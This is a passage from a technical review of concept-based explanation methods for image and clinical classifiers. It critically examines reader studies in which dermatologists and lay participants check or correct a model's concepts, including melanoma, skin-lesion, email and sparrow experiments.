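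Daneshjou and colleagues checked the labels in two ways. A second dermatologist reviewed the concepts marked in 323 images and agreed with 97.6% of them, but this check could not reveal concepts that the first dermatologist had missed. Two more dermatologists labelled 956 images independently, and their labels agreed with the original ones 94% of the time. If this figure counts every concept for every image, it is weak evidence that the labels are reliable, because the DDI images have about 2.5 of the 48 concepts each and someone who marked nothing would reach about 95% agreement.

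The debugging example uses DeepDerm, an existing network that classifies lesions as benign or malignant. Its AUC was only 0.595 on DDI and 0.528 on the darkest skin tones, which is close to guessing. Daneshjou and colleagues learned vectors for the 22 concepts with at least 50 images in Fitzpatrick17k and ran CCE on DeepDerm's mistakes. They set the penalty α to 0.0001, a thousand times weaker than in the original experiments, so it did less to keep the list of concepts short.

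In one example, DeepDerm classified a malignant lesion as benign. The explanation was that the lesion had too little telangiectasia (visible small blood vessels), ulceration and friability (tissue that looks as if it would bleed easily). All three can occur in skin cancer. A dermatologist still has to look at the photo to interpret this. If the lesion has an ulcer, the network may have failed to detect it, and better training images of ulcers might help. If it has none, the cancer lacks a typical sign, and the explanation mainly shows what would have changed the network's classification. In that case, the network might need more training images of cancers without ulcers.

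Daneshjou and colleagues show such explanations as examples and don't score them against known causes. They also used the 22 concepts to convert DeepDerm into a post-hoc CBM, which had an AUC of 0.639 on DDI. The CBM's weight for "scar" counted towards benign, which looks like a bad general rule because skin cancer can return beside the scar from an earlier operation. A later study with clinicians, described below, used concepts from SkinCon.

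### Concepts in patient records

Concept counterfactuals also exist for tables of patient data. *Interpretable Local Concept-based Explanation with Human Feedback to Predict All-cause Mortality* (Elshawi and Al-Mallah, 2022) introduces a method called CLEF and applies it to a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The forest sorted 34,212 patients into high and low risk of death after a treadmill test. For each patient, CLEF fits a small decision tree or a logistic regression that approximates the forest's predictions for similar patients, using five concepts such as hypertension.

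Unlike a concept vector, a CLEF concept is a list of conditions that a doctor can read, and the concept is present if any of them holds. A clinician starts each list with one feature. The program then proposes seven more, preferring those that improve the imitation and resemble features already on the list, and the clinician accepts or rejects each one. The experiments simulated this feedback. Al-Mallah had written the full definitions in advance, and the program accepted every proposal that matched them.

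The imitations made the same predictions as the forest for 87% to 88% of patients, and the learned concepts matched the prepared definitions for 98%. In another experiment, Elshawi and Al-Mallah planted a false rule that diabetes lowers the risk of death. All 25 participants with valid answers detected the problem using CLEF's display, compared with 80% using the other display. The participants were postgraduate students, so the result is weak evidence of how clinicians would do.

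CLEF doesn't need the right answer, because it only identifies what would change the prediction. In one example, a patient with hypertension, obesity and dyslipidemia (abnormal blood fats) is predicted to be at high risk, and the prediction changes to low risk if dyslipidemia is absent. But a body mass index above 30 meets the definitions of both dyslipidemia and obesity, so a patient recorded as obese because of that index can't lose dyslipidemia and remain obese. The definition of dyslipidemia also includes taking statins, so stopping the medicine could count as part of the improvement. The change also flips the prediction of the small model that imitates the forest, and might not flip the forest's own prediction.

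### From a repair to a cause

CCE avoids the last of these problems because it changes the network's own representation. But a change that restores the right label does not necessarily show what caused the mistake. Suppose the right diagnosis is 1 point behind the wrong one in log-odds. Removing one unit of blur would gain 4 points, and adding one unit of zoom would gain 2. Removing 0.25 units of blur or adding 0.5 units of zoom would therefore close the gap, and the penalty on large coefficients favours the smaller change, blur. If the photo is only slightly blurred, a sharp new photo might remove just 0.1 units and leave the diagnosis wrong, while a close-up might add enough zoom to correct it. The largest coefficient therefore identifies a small change to the representation that helps correct the label, but the photographer may not be able to make that change.

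A mistake can also have many possible repairs. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) listed minimal sets of concepts whose removal changes a network's prediction. For misclassified photos of trucks, one version of their search found about 400 such sets per photo, none with more than two concepts. Some of these changes may lead to another wrong label, so there may be fewer true repairs. CCE returns one combination, which depends partly on its settings. Canizales and colleagues look for sets that recur across many photos with the same mistake, an approach that belongs with the methods for grouping mistakes.

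The explanation can also only include concepts that are in the bank. When Abid and colleagues removed "bed" from the bank, the top five concepts for the classifier whose training images showed dogs only with beds were sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle and headboard. A user could probably guess the missing concept from these. Without "snow", the top five were mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight, and someone who didn't know about the snow might have suspected vehicles.

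Even a concept in the bank may have an inaccurate vector. CCE learns its vectors with support vector machines, which look for the direction that best separates images with and without a concept. *Navigating Neural Space* shows that this can differ from the direction in which the concept itself changes the representation. To measure the true direction, the researchers added timestamps to some melanoma photos and, in a separate test, brightened some X-rays of children's hands. A vector based on the difference between the average representations of images with and without the concept was closer to the true direction at every layer tested, although the support vector machines separated the images better. CCE's 70% accuracy threshold is based on separation, so a concept can pass it even if moving along its vector also changes something else. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil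 Concepts of Influence* (2025) presents a method that learns two directions per concept, one for detecting it and another for adding or removing it.

The method also requires the correct label, so it suits retrospective review. In live review, the user could enter any diagnosis, and the method would search for changes that favour it, even if the network's original answer was right. A wrong reference label causes the same problem. The diagnoses in Fitzpatrick17k were not confirmed by biopsy, so some of the "mistakes" in the first skin experiment may have been correct predictions. This is less likely with DDI, whose diagnoses were confirmed by biopsy.

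CCE also changes the classifier's internal numbers without showing what the changed image would look like, so a dermatologist can't check whether "less blur" also altered the lesion. Later methods generate the image. *CoLa-DCE* (Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid, 2024) selects a few of the classifier's internal channels as concepts, uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to change the picture only through those channels, and shows where each change occurs. It needs no labelled concept bank, and users don't have to supply the right label because it takes the alternative class from a similar image that the network classifies differently. With 20 channels, the new image changed the classifier's prediction in 82% to 85% of cases, compared with 92% to 96% when the generator could change everything. The main tests used everyday photos, and people still have to work out what each channel represents.

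*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) instead builds a concept bottleneck and a classifier into the image generator. Users can switch named concepts on or off, and the generator changes the relevant regions while accounting for concepts that occur together. These concepts are easier to understand than internal channels, but the images explain only the built-in classifier, so a hospital would need another method to find out why its existing network misread an X-ray.

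## Melanoma: how dermatologists respond to explained errors

Two reader studies tested concept explanations on dermatologists who did not know which of the system's diagnoses were wrong. In a reader study, clinicians diagnose the same cases with different kinds of support. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from moles, first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and an explanation. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, gave 76 dermatologists the system's diagnosis with and without an explanation and recorded their eye movements. The same group at the German Cancer Research Center led both studies.

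### Two characteristics make a melanoma

The system reads dermoscopic images, which are magnified pictures of the skin. For the first study, Chanda and colleagues listed ten characteristics that suggest melanoma, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge, and eight that suggest a nevus, such as a single pattern in a single colour. Fourteen dermatologists selected the characteristics they saw in 3,611 images of biopsied lesions and outlined where each one appeared. A neural network then learned to predict the characteristics, and the training penalised it when its heatmap for a characteristic missed the outlined region.

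The system diagnoses melanoma if the network detects at least two melanoma characteristics, and a nevus otherwise. The network is the concept predictor, and this counting rule is the label predictor. The system's balanced accuracy was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network trained without the characteristics.

Suppose a harmless mole has a real grey area and no other melanoma characteristic. The system counts one characteristic and correctly reports a nevus. But if the network mistakes specks of dirt near the edge for black dots, the count rises to two and the system reports melanoma. A dermatologist who knows the rule can test this diagnosis without any software. She looks for the dots, finds dirt, and subtracts one from the count, which changes the diagnosis back to nevus. If the network had falsely detected two characteristics besides the grey area, she would have to reject both,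 because rejecting only one would leave the count at two.

Moles with one real melanoma characteristic are much more likely to trigger false alarms than moles with none. Seven of the ten melanoma characteristics can occur anywhere on the body, while the other three apply only to scars, faces, or palms and soles. If the network falsely detects each absent characteristic with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, about 4% of moles with none of the seven will trigger a false alarm, compared with about 26% of moles with one.

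The interface described the characteristics in words and showed whether the evidence for each was strong or weak. It also outlined the regions that had influenced the network most. Chanda and colleagues chose outlines because the dermatologists they consulted found that heatmaps hid the lesion. The interface outlined weakly detected characteristics only if the network had found no strong ones. This makes some false alarms harder to check, because the characteristic that raised the count from one to two may be weakly detected and have no outline.

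Explanations for benign diagnoses were less useful. The rule counts only melanoma characteristics, so a nevus characteristic in the explanation did not affect the diagnosis. The most common nevus characteristic was "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that resembles a melanoma. This is closer to a conclusion than to a property that a second dermatologist could check. One annotator had chosen it for most of the nevi, and many clinicians in the study disagreed with it.

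The annotators also knew each biopsy result, and their task was to explain it. A dermatologist who knows that a lesion is harmless may ignore a faint grey area that she would have marked in a melanoma. Some annotations may therefore reflect the diagnosis as well as the image.

### Three rounds with the same lesions

Of the 116 clinicians, 115 were dermatologists, including 33 still in training. Each clinician diagnosed 15 images of seven melanomas and seven moles, with one image repeated. They could choose between melanoma, a mole to leave in place, and a mole to remove. The rounds were at least two weeks apart, and nobody told the clinicians that they were diagnosing the same lesions again.

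The preprint, which Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023) released under the same title, gives separate results for melanomas and moles.

| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanomas recognised as melanoma | 59.6% | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| Moles recognised as moles | 72.8% | 80.8% | 78.6% |
| Melanomas the clinicians would remove | 74.5% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
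| Moles the clinicians would leave in place | 57.6% | 48.8% | 46.0% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10) | 6.66 | 7.52 | 7.78 |
| Trust in the system's diagnosis (1 to 10) | – | 6.72 | 6.96 |

Seeing the system's diagnosis clearly improved clinicians' accuracy, but the further gain of 0.9 points from adding explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). With explanations, 52 clinicians became more accurate, 34 became less accurate, and 30 stayed the same. Even with explanations, their average accuracy was below the system's 81%, so most would probably have done better by accepting every diagnosis.

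Explanations seem to have made the clinicians readier to diagnose melanoma, since they recognised more melanomas but fewer moles. The decision to remove a lesion may matter more to the patient than the diagnosis, because a removed melanoma goes to the laboratory even if the clinician mistook it for a mole. Explanations barely changed the share of melanomas that the clinicians would remove, which was already about 90%. With explanations, the clinicians would also have removed slightly more harmless moles.

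Confidence and trust rose by about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. Chanda and colleagues report these increases as 12% and 18%, which makes them seem much larger. The team probably averaged the percentage change for each image, which exaggerates increases from low scores. If a clinician's trust rises from 2 to 4 on one image and falls from 4 to 2 on another, the changes are +100% and −50%. Their average is +25%, although her average trust has not changed.

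### When the system was wrong

When the system's diagnosis was wrong, the clinicians agreed with it 63% of the time without explanations and 67.9% of the time with them. The average increase per clinician was 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9). This interval rules out a large improvement in catching mistakes. It includes both a slight improvement and a decline of more than ten points, so the study doesn't establish that explanations made clinicians worse at catching them.

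The interval is wide because each clinician saw few mistakes. If 19% of the diagnoses were wrong, each clinician saw about three wrong ones, so changing her mind about one moved her own rate by a third. Groups of clinicians also reviewed the same images, so a few unusual lesions could have influenced the result.

Agreement with all diagnoses, right or wrong, rose significantly, by 2.4 points. A rough calculation shows why accuracy improved so little. If 19% of the diagnoses were wrong, the extra agreement with those lowered accuracy by about 0.9 points, while the extra agreement with right diagnoses raised it by about 1.5. The net gain of about 0.6 points is close to the 0.9 that Chanda and colleagues measured. On these figures, the clinicians followed the system somewhat more often but did not get better at telling when to follow it.

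*Overreliance* means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, but a dermatologist's agreement with a wrong diagnosis doesn't prove overreliance. The dermatologist may have made the same mistake without help, because the lesion can mislead people too. A better measure would count how often clinicians who had diagnosed a lesion correctly in the first round changed to the system's wrong answer. The 63% and 67.9% both come from rounds in which the clinicians saw the system's diagnosis, so they don't separate these changes from mistakes the clinicians would have made anyway.

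The fixed order of the rounds is also a problem. Explanations always came last, when the clinicians were seeing the lesions for the third time and the system's diagnoses for the second. Practice may have helped them reject the system's mistakes, in which case the comparison understates any overreliance that the explanations caused. The comparison could also overstate this effect, because the clinicians may have grown used to following the system. A control group that saw the plain diagnosis again in the third round would have shown how much clinicians' responses change without explanations.

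The clinicians also paid little attention to the system's uncertainty warnings. In the third round, they could see when it had found no strong evidence for any characteristic, which happened for 29% of the images they diagnosed. Their average trust was 6.96 in those cases and 6.95 in the others. A dermatologist looking for false alarms should check the diagnoses without strong evidence first.

Explanations may fail to expose mistakes partly because dermatologists often disagree about the characteristics themselves. In the first round, the clinicians chose characteristics from the same list to explain their own diagnoses. Chanda and colleagues compared each pair of clinicians who had diagnosed the same image, scoring the pair 1 if they chose the same characteristics and 0 if they had none in common. A pair who each chose two characteristics and shared one would score 0.5. The average was only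 0.28, about the same as the 0.27 between clinicians and the system. If one dermatologist rejects the black dots in an explanation, a colleague may well accept them.

When the clinicians and the system both diagnosed melanoma, the clinicians trusted the system somewhat more if both had also named the same characteristics (a correlation of 0.23). Naming the same characteristics shows that the system agrees with an expert, but not that its explanation is faithful to how it reached the diagnosis. Trust may therefore be highest when the system and the dermatologist misread a lesion in the same way.

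### Eye movements and disagreement

In the eye-tracking study, each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, first with only the system's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with an explanation as well. They never diagnosed the images without the system. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Each image accounts for 6.25 points of a dermatologist's accuracy, so the 2.8-point gain equals a little less than half an image per person. Accuracy rose for 34 of the 76 dermatologists, fell for 20, and did not change for 22.

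Chanda and colleagues counted *fixations*, moments when the eyes rest on one point. Dermatologists made more of them when they disagreed with the system than when they agreed, averaging 19.6 per image versus 14.2 with the plain diagnosis and 22.7 versus 16.7 with explanations. An average fixation lasted about 0.3 seconds, so the difference is less than two seconds per image. The higher counts with explanations are to be expected, since the screen also contained text and outlines.

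The dermatologists may have looked longer because they disagreed with the system, but a difficult lesion could also cause both the disagreement and the longer look. Chanda and colleagues suggest that an interface could offer further clarification when it detects hesitation or prolonged looking. This might help a dermatologist who already doubts the system. It would be less useful to one who accepts a wrong diagnosis, because the dermatologists made fewer fixations when they agreed with the system.

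For wrong predictions, the paper reports only that there was no significant difference between the two rounds. This appears among the fixation results, so it presumably concerns how much the dermatologists looked rather than whether they accepted the mistakes.

The published counts allow a better estimate for the 25 dermatologists who used a dedicated eye tracker instead of a webcam. They made 400 diagnoses in each round. With explanations, their agreements with the system rose from 342 to 355, and their correct diagnoses rose from 336 (84.0%) to 345 (86.3%). Because only two diagnoses were possible, each additional agreement added a correct diagnosis if the system was right and removed one if it was wrong. Assuming that the system gave the same diagnoses in both rounds, 11 of the 13 additional agreements were with correct predictions and two were with wrong ones.

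A difference of two is much too small to show that explanations increased overreliance. But this group improved by accepting more of the system's correct diagnoses, not by rejecting more of its mistakes. In both rounds, these dermatologists agreed with the system more often than they were right, so they must have accepted more of its mistakes than they rejected.

### Why only the second study found a gain

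Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why the results differed. Dermatologists in the second study only had to give a diagnosis, while those in the first also rated their confidence and trust. The newer system was more accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on test images from the same sources as its training data. It also displayed only the characteristic predicted with the highest confidence, which is easier to read and more likely to be correct than a full list. These reasons are plausible, but neither study varied these factors separately.

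The two results may also differ less than they seem to. The gains were 0.9 and 2.8 points, each with a standard error of roughly one point, judging by the published p-values. Chance could easily produce a difference of 1.9 points, so the fact that only one result was significant doesn't show that explanations worked in the second study and failed in the first.

The fixed order could also explain some of the gain. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that radiologists rarely remember individual images, and they think the same is probably true of dermatologists. But people can get better at using a system without remembering any of the images. In the first study, the clinicians had already seen the images twice before the explanations appeared, so they may have had less left to gain from practice.

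A table in the preprint, which Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024) released under the same title, divides 61 of the dermatologists by years of experience. Those with more than ten years gained only 0.4 points on average, while the other three groups gained between 2.1 and 2.6. The 61 averaged a gain of about 1.6 points, so the 15 who are not in the table must have averaged about 7.5. Those 15 account for roughly half of the total improvement, and a result that depends so much on a small group may not hold for other dermatologists.

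To train the newer system on images without annotated characteristics, Chanda and colleagues gave it separate outputs for the diagnosis and the characteristics. Both outputs use the same internal representation, but unlike the older system, the newer one does not compute the diagnosis from the characteristics. It is therefore not a concept bottleneck model in the strict sense, and a wrongly detected characteristic cannot cause a false alarm by raising a count.

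Both versions of the paper illustrate an example in which, according to the preprint, the system predicted melanoma "because of" pseudopods, finger-like projections at the edge of the lesion. The design doesn't justify that wording. If a dermatologist finds no pseudopods, she has a reason to doubt the output for characteristics, but she can't tell whether the diagnosis depended on them. The explanation may still help her by pointing out a real feature she had overlooked, which is useful evidence even if the model didn't use it. The gain in accuracy is therefore not evidence that the explanations were faithful.

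### Lesions that networks and dermatologists both misread

Some lesions are hard for both the system and the person checking it to diagnose. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, looked for such lesions in ISIC 2019, a large public collection of dermoscopic images with eight possible diagnoses. They divided the collection into five parts and trained five types of network on four parts at a time, so that five networks classified each image without having trained on it. All five were wrong about 823 images. When the researchers shuffled each network's errors at random among the images, they found at most about three images that all five got wrong.

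Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 that all five networks had classified correctly. They did not see the networks' diagnoses or any explanations. Cino and colleagues compared the majority diagnosis for each image with the reference label, using Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance.

| | Images all five networks got right | Images all five networks got wrong |
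|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority diagnosis | 66.2% | 29.6% |
| Agreement with the label (Cohen's kappa) | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Agreement among the dermatologists (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.456 | 0.275 |

The dermatologists recognised 31 of the 58 difficult melanomas for which there was a majority diagnosis, but they also diagnosed 13 of the 26 difficult moles as melanoma. They were thus almost as likely to call a difficult mole a melanoma as to recognise a real one. A reviewer who relied on such diagnoses could correct many of the networks' mistakes but would also introduce many new ones.

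Wrong labels probably don't explain most of the result. Cino and colleagues could trace the labels of 254 of the difficult images, and laboratory examination of the tissue had confirmed 245 of those labels.

Poor image quality explains less than the paper's abstract suggests. Cino and colleagues call it a primary driver of the failures, and the dermatologists did mark 18 images as blurred or otherwise inadequate. But the researchers excluded the inadequate images before they calculated the results for the difficult group, so the low agreement must have other causes as well. Automatic filtering can also discard good images. One setting of their blur detector removed 83% of the blurred images and 37% of the good ones.

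These findings affect how to read the 63% agreement with wrong diagnoses in the first melanoma study. In earlier work, doctors were less accurate on images that a model had misclassified, but Cino and colleagues point out that difficult images could produce this pattern without any influence from the model. Some clinicians in the melanoma study may likewise have agreed with a wrong diagnosis because the lesion looked that way to them. Both studies used images from the public HAM10000 collection, so some of the same difficult lesions may appear in both.

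The results don't show how many of a system's mistakes are of this kind, because Cino and colleagues selected images that five networks had all misclassified. A mistake that only one network makes is often easier to recognise. The task also included six diagnoses besides melanoma and nevus.

For the truly ambiguous lesions, a better explanation of the image is unlikely to help. A system could describe every visible characteristic correctly and still give the wrong diagnosis, because the image doesn't contain enough information to decide. The dermatologist would need more than the image, such as the lesion's history, an examination of the patient or a biopsy. In live review, she doesn't know that the lesion belongs to this group, but a second opinion may help her recognize it, since the dermatologists also disagreed more with each other on these images.

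## Skin lesions, emails and birds: letting people correct the concepts

The dermatologists in the melanoma studies could read an explanation but could not change it. Most of the evidence for letting reviewers correct concepts comes from oracle corrections, but two research teams have tested how people make corrections themselves. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, studied dermatology clinicians and Blackjack players. Bogani and colleagues studied lay people who judged emails and bird photos.

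### Twelve clinicians and ten photos

Furby and colleagues asked 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology to each diagnose ten photos from SkinCon as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a common harmless growth. The model estimated 22 of SkinCon's clinical concepts and used them to predict whether the lesion was malignant. Its accuracy was 88% on the full test set but only 70% on the ten photos, so each clinician saw three wrong predictions.

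The clinicians saw the model's diagnosis, a scrollable list of concept scores, and a slider for each score. Moving a slider updated the diagnosis immediately. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

Seven of the 12 moved at least one slider. They made 93 changes, but two people made almost 60 of them. Furby and colleagues counted 48 changes as error corrections because the clinician moved a slider once and left it close to 0 or 1. The other 45 were repeated or partial moves, which may have been attempts to find out how the model worked. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis.

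The clinicians probably left most of the wrong scores uncorrected. Together they saw 2,640 concept scores (12 clinicians, ten photos each, 22 concepts per photo). The model's concept accuracy was 91%, so if these photos were typical, about 230 scores were wrong, nearly five times the number of error corrections.

### Better concepts without better diagnoses

The clinicians' changes mostly moved the concept scores closer to SkinCon's annotations or left them equally close. But the model's diagnoses were generally no more accurate after the changes, and they tended to get worse as clinicians made more of them. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model relies on different concepts than clinicians do. This is plausible, since few of the changes altered a diagnosis.

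Other explanations also fit. The 22 concepts may not contain enough information to tell the two conditions apart. A clinician may have corrected only one of two errors that had offset each other. Some final slider positions may have been experiments rather than opinions about the lesion. And 70% of the diagnoses were already right, so in those cases a correction could only leave the diagnosis unchanged or make it wrong. An oracle correction of the same ten photos would help separate these explanations.

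### What the agreement figures can show

The clinicians changed concepts in 32 of their 120 diagnoses. They agreed with the model's initial prediction in 21 of those cases (65.6%) and in 72 of the other 88 (81.8%). The first figure is closer to the model's accuracy of 70%. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that interventions help people trust the model to the right degree.

It seems at least as likely that the disagreement came first, since a clinician who already disagrees with a diagnosis has more reason to touch the sliders. An agreement rate that matches the model's accuracy is also not enough, because the clinician has to agree when the model is right. This model is right 70% of the time, so if she accepted a random 70% of its diagnoses and chose the other condition in the rest, she would be right only 58% of the time.

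The p-value of 0.03 also overstates how certain the difference is. A one-tailed t-test gives the same value if it treats all 120 diagnoses as independent, but they came from only 12 people looking at the same ten photos.

Furby and colleagues also report that agreement rose to 78.1% after the interventions, but this figure counts agreement with any prediction the model displayed along the way. Once a slider had flipped the diagnosis, the model had displayed both possible answers, so the clinician counted as agreeing whichever she chose. Agreement with the model's final prediction was still 65.6%.

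For someone interested in mistakes, it matters more how often the clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis. They were right in 94 of the 120 cases and agreed with the initial prediction in 93. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, these totals imply that they accepted about 90% of the model's right diagnoses and about half of its wrong ones. (The totals do not fit together exactly, so one case may be miscounted.)

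The clinicians rejected half of the mistakes, but the study can't show that the concepts were responsible. As Bogani and colleagues point out, it had no group that worked unaided, saw only the diagnosis, or saw concepts without being able to change them. The clinicians might have rejected the same mistakes after looking at the photo alone. The seven who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time and the five who did not were right 78.0% of the time, but they chose for themselves whether to use the sliders, so this comparison can't isolate the sliders' effect.

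The sample is small but not unusual for the field. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies, which had an average of 34.5 participants. About half of the purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer participants.

### A card game with known rules

The Blackjack study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students. The model used pictures of the cards to estimate concepts such as the player's total and the dealer's first card, and then suggested a move. Some groups had a model whose suggestions were right 99% of the time on test data, and others had one that was right 81% of the time. Furby and colleagues also varied whether people saw the concepts and whether they could change them.

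Showing the concepts improved play. With the accurate model, people who saw concepts made the correct move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only the suggestion. With the less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The sliders did not significantly improve play further, and only 23 of the 52 people who had them used them.

Unlike in the skin study, corrections did not reduce the accuracy of the weaker model's suggestions, and sometimes raised it. This may be because the researchers took the correct moves from a published strategy guide, which bases them on the same facts as the concepts. A corrected list of concepts should therefore lead to the right suggestion, whereas no such rule connects SkinCon's concepts to melanoma.

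### Emails and sparrows with four levels of support

Bogani and colleagues included the comparisons that the clinician study lacked. They analysed 363 people in the email experiment and 342 in the bird experiment, in four groups. One group worked without the model, one saw the model's label, one saw the label with six concepts, and one saw the label and concepts and could switch the concepts on or off. Everyone judged ten items, of which the model got eight right and two wrong.

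The email task was familiar but used debatable concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". Two of the researchers marked these concepts independently and agreed on only 74% of them. In the bird task, which was unfamiliar, participants had to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. Its concepts, such as "white throat" and "striped chest", were more visible, and the two researchers agreed on them 90% of the time.

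| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support improved accuracy. For sparrows, only the two groups with concepts did significantly better than people working alone. But neither concept group differed significantly from the label-only group overall in either experiment, and letting people edit the concepts added at most one point.

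Showing concepts helped most clearly on the emails that the model misjudged. People who saw concepts they could not edit judged 68% of these emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. People working alone did about as well as those with concepts, so the concepts seem to have kept people from being misled by the model's wrong label rather than helped them understand the emails better.

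This result is tentative because its p-value was 0.047 after adjustment for multiple comparisons and the pool contained only six misjudged emails. It also did not recur with the sparrows. On the misjudged photos, people with concepts did about as well as people with only the label, and people working alone tended to do better than both groups, though not significantly.

### How many wrong concepts people corrected

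The bird experiment should have suited corrections well. When Bogani and colleagues gave the label predictor the annotated concepts, it predicted the right species for all 59 test photos, so a participant who set all six concepts to their annotated values should have obtained the right species every time. For emails, the predictor was right 93% of the time when given the annotated concepts, so some mistakes would have remained even after a perfect correction.

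In practice, people who could edit the concepts were right about only 60% of the misjudged sparrows. They changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. People were much more likely to change wrong concepts than right ones, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged. Even excluding participants who never changed anything, people left about half of the wrong sparrow concepts and two-thirds of the wrong email concepts unchanged.

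The sparrow concepts were easier to see than the email concepts, but at least two had names that did not match what their scores measured, which may have confused participants. One was labelled "brown crown" in the dataset but shown to participants as "crested head", defined as a small tuft of feathers. Someone who saw a brown head without a tuft could have followed the instructions and switched off a concept that the model had detected correctly. Another score measured the colour of the nape, the back of the neck, but was shown as "warm-coloured eyebrow".

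### People who chose to intervene

In the bird experiment, participants who could edit concepts were right in 88% of the trials in which they changed a concept and in 79% of the others. About a third of those who could edit never did (30 of 86 people for sparrows and 31 of 87 for emails). When Bogani and colleagues left these people out, accuracy in the editing group rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79%.

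This comparison has a self-selection problem. Judging from the figures, the people who never edited were right about 77% of the time. They may have been less careful or less motivated. The label-only group presumably included similar people, but they can't be identified because no one in that group had anything to edit. Excluding less careful people from only one group would raise that group's average even if editing had no effect.

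Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole result because the same exclusion did not produce a comparable improvement in the email experiment. Their supplementary tables make this reply less convincing, because they show an improvement for emails too, though a smaller one. For emails, the exclusion raised the editing group's odds of a right answer (the ratio of right to wrong answers) from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of people working alone, an increase of 24%. For sparrows, it raised them from 1.98 to 2.69 times, an increase of 36%. Careful people may also gain more on sparrows, where a closer look reveals the markings, than on emails.

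Comparing trials gives a better argument. The analysis behind the 88% and 79% adjusts for each participant's average accuracy and each photo's difficulty. Even among people who edited at least once, the odds of a right answer were almost three times as high in trials with an edit. The gap is therefore unlikely to arise because some people are generally more careful than others. But the same person may look more closely at some photos than at others, and a closer look could lead to both an edit and a right answer. In the email experiment, accuracy was about the same in trials with an edit (82%) and without one (83%).

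The safest comparison includes everyone who could edit the concepts, whether or not they did. Their accuracy for sparrows was 83%, compared with 82% for people who could only read the concepts. This comparison is also more relevant to a hospital or bank deciding whether to add the feature, since it can't choose only the users who will use it.

The groups in the bird experiment were not perfectly comparable. Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed, 130 had worked without support and only nine had editable concepts. To fill the gaps, the researchers assigned the last 151 recruits to particular groups instead of at random. The results were the same for the first 400 recruits alone, but this does not correct for the uneven exclusions. If the checks removed careless people, those left in the unaided group were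 more attentive than people in the other groups, and the experiment may understate how much the support helped.

### Wrong concepts beside a right label

A wrong concept can also do harm when the model's label is right, because someone who sees "striped chest" beside a plain-chested bird may reasonably doubt the species name too. Bogani and colleagues examined this in the bird experiment, using only trials in which the model had named the right species. No trial had more than two wrong concepts.

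Among people who could not edit the concepts, each additional wrong concept multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.72. If 90% of people accepted the right label when all the concepts were right, about 87% would accept it with one wrong concept and 82% with two. Among people who could edit, wrong concepts made little difference, and accuracy rose slightly.

This could be because switching off a wrong concept shows participants whether the label depended on it. If a participant switches off "striped chest" and the model still predicts "Savannah sparrow", she learns that it didn't, which she would otherwise have to guess. In a clinic, the switch could stop a doctor from rejecting a correct diagnosis because of one false entry in the list of concepts.

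The evidence for it is weak, though. The difference between the two groups was barely significant (p = 0.042), neither group's own trend was significant, and Bogani and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They left out the emails because the two researchers had disagreed too often about which concepts were present.

Overall trust in the model did not differ between the groups in either experiment. But people who had used the editing function were less inclined than the label-only group to say that the model could outperform a novice, perhaps because they had noticed more of its mistakes.

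### How many concepts a person can check

Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts to keep the task manageable, and Furby and colleagues put their 22 concepts in a scrollable list so that people saw fewer at once. Both cite *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which tested how people cope with longer lists.

In the study, 125 people recruited online looked at photos of places such as shops and bedrooms. Participants marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts they could see, such as a sofa or a television. The interface used their marks to calculate a score for each of four types of place, and participants then guessed which type the model had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example photos of each type instead of concepts.

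| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per photo | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Time per concept | 2.2 s | 1.7 s | 1.4 s | – |
| Share of visible concepts that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Accuracy in predicting the model's output | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

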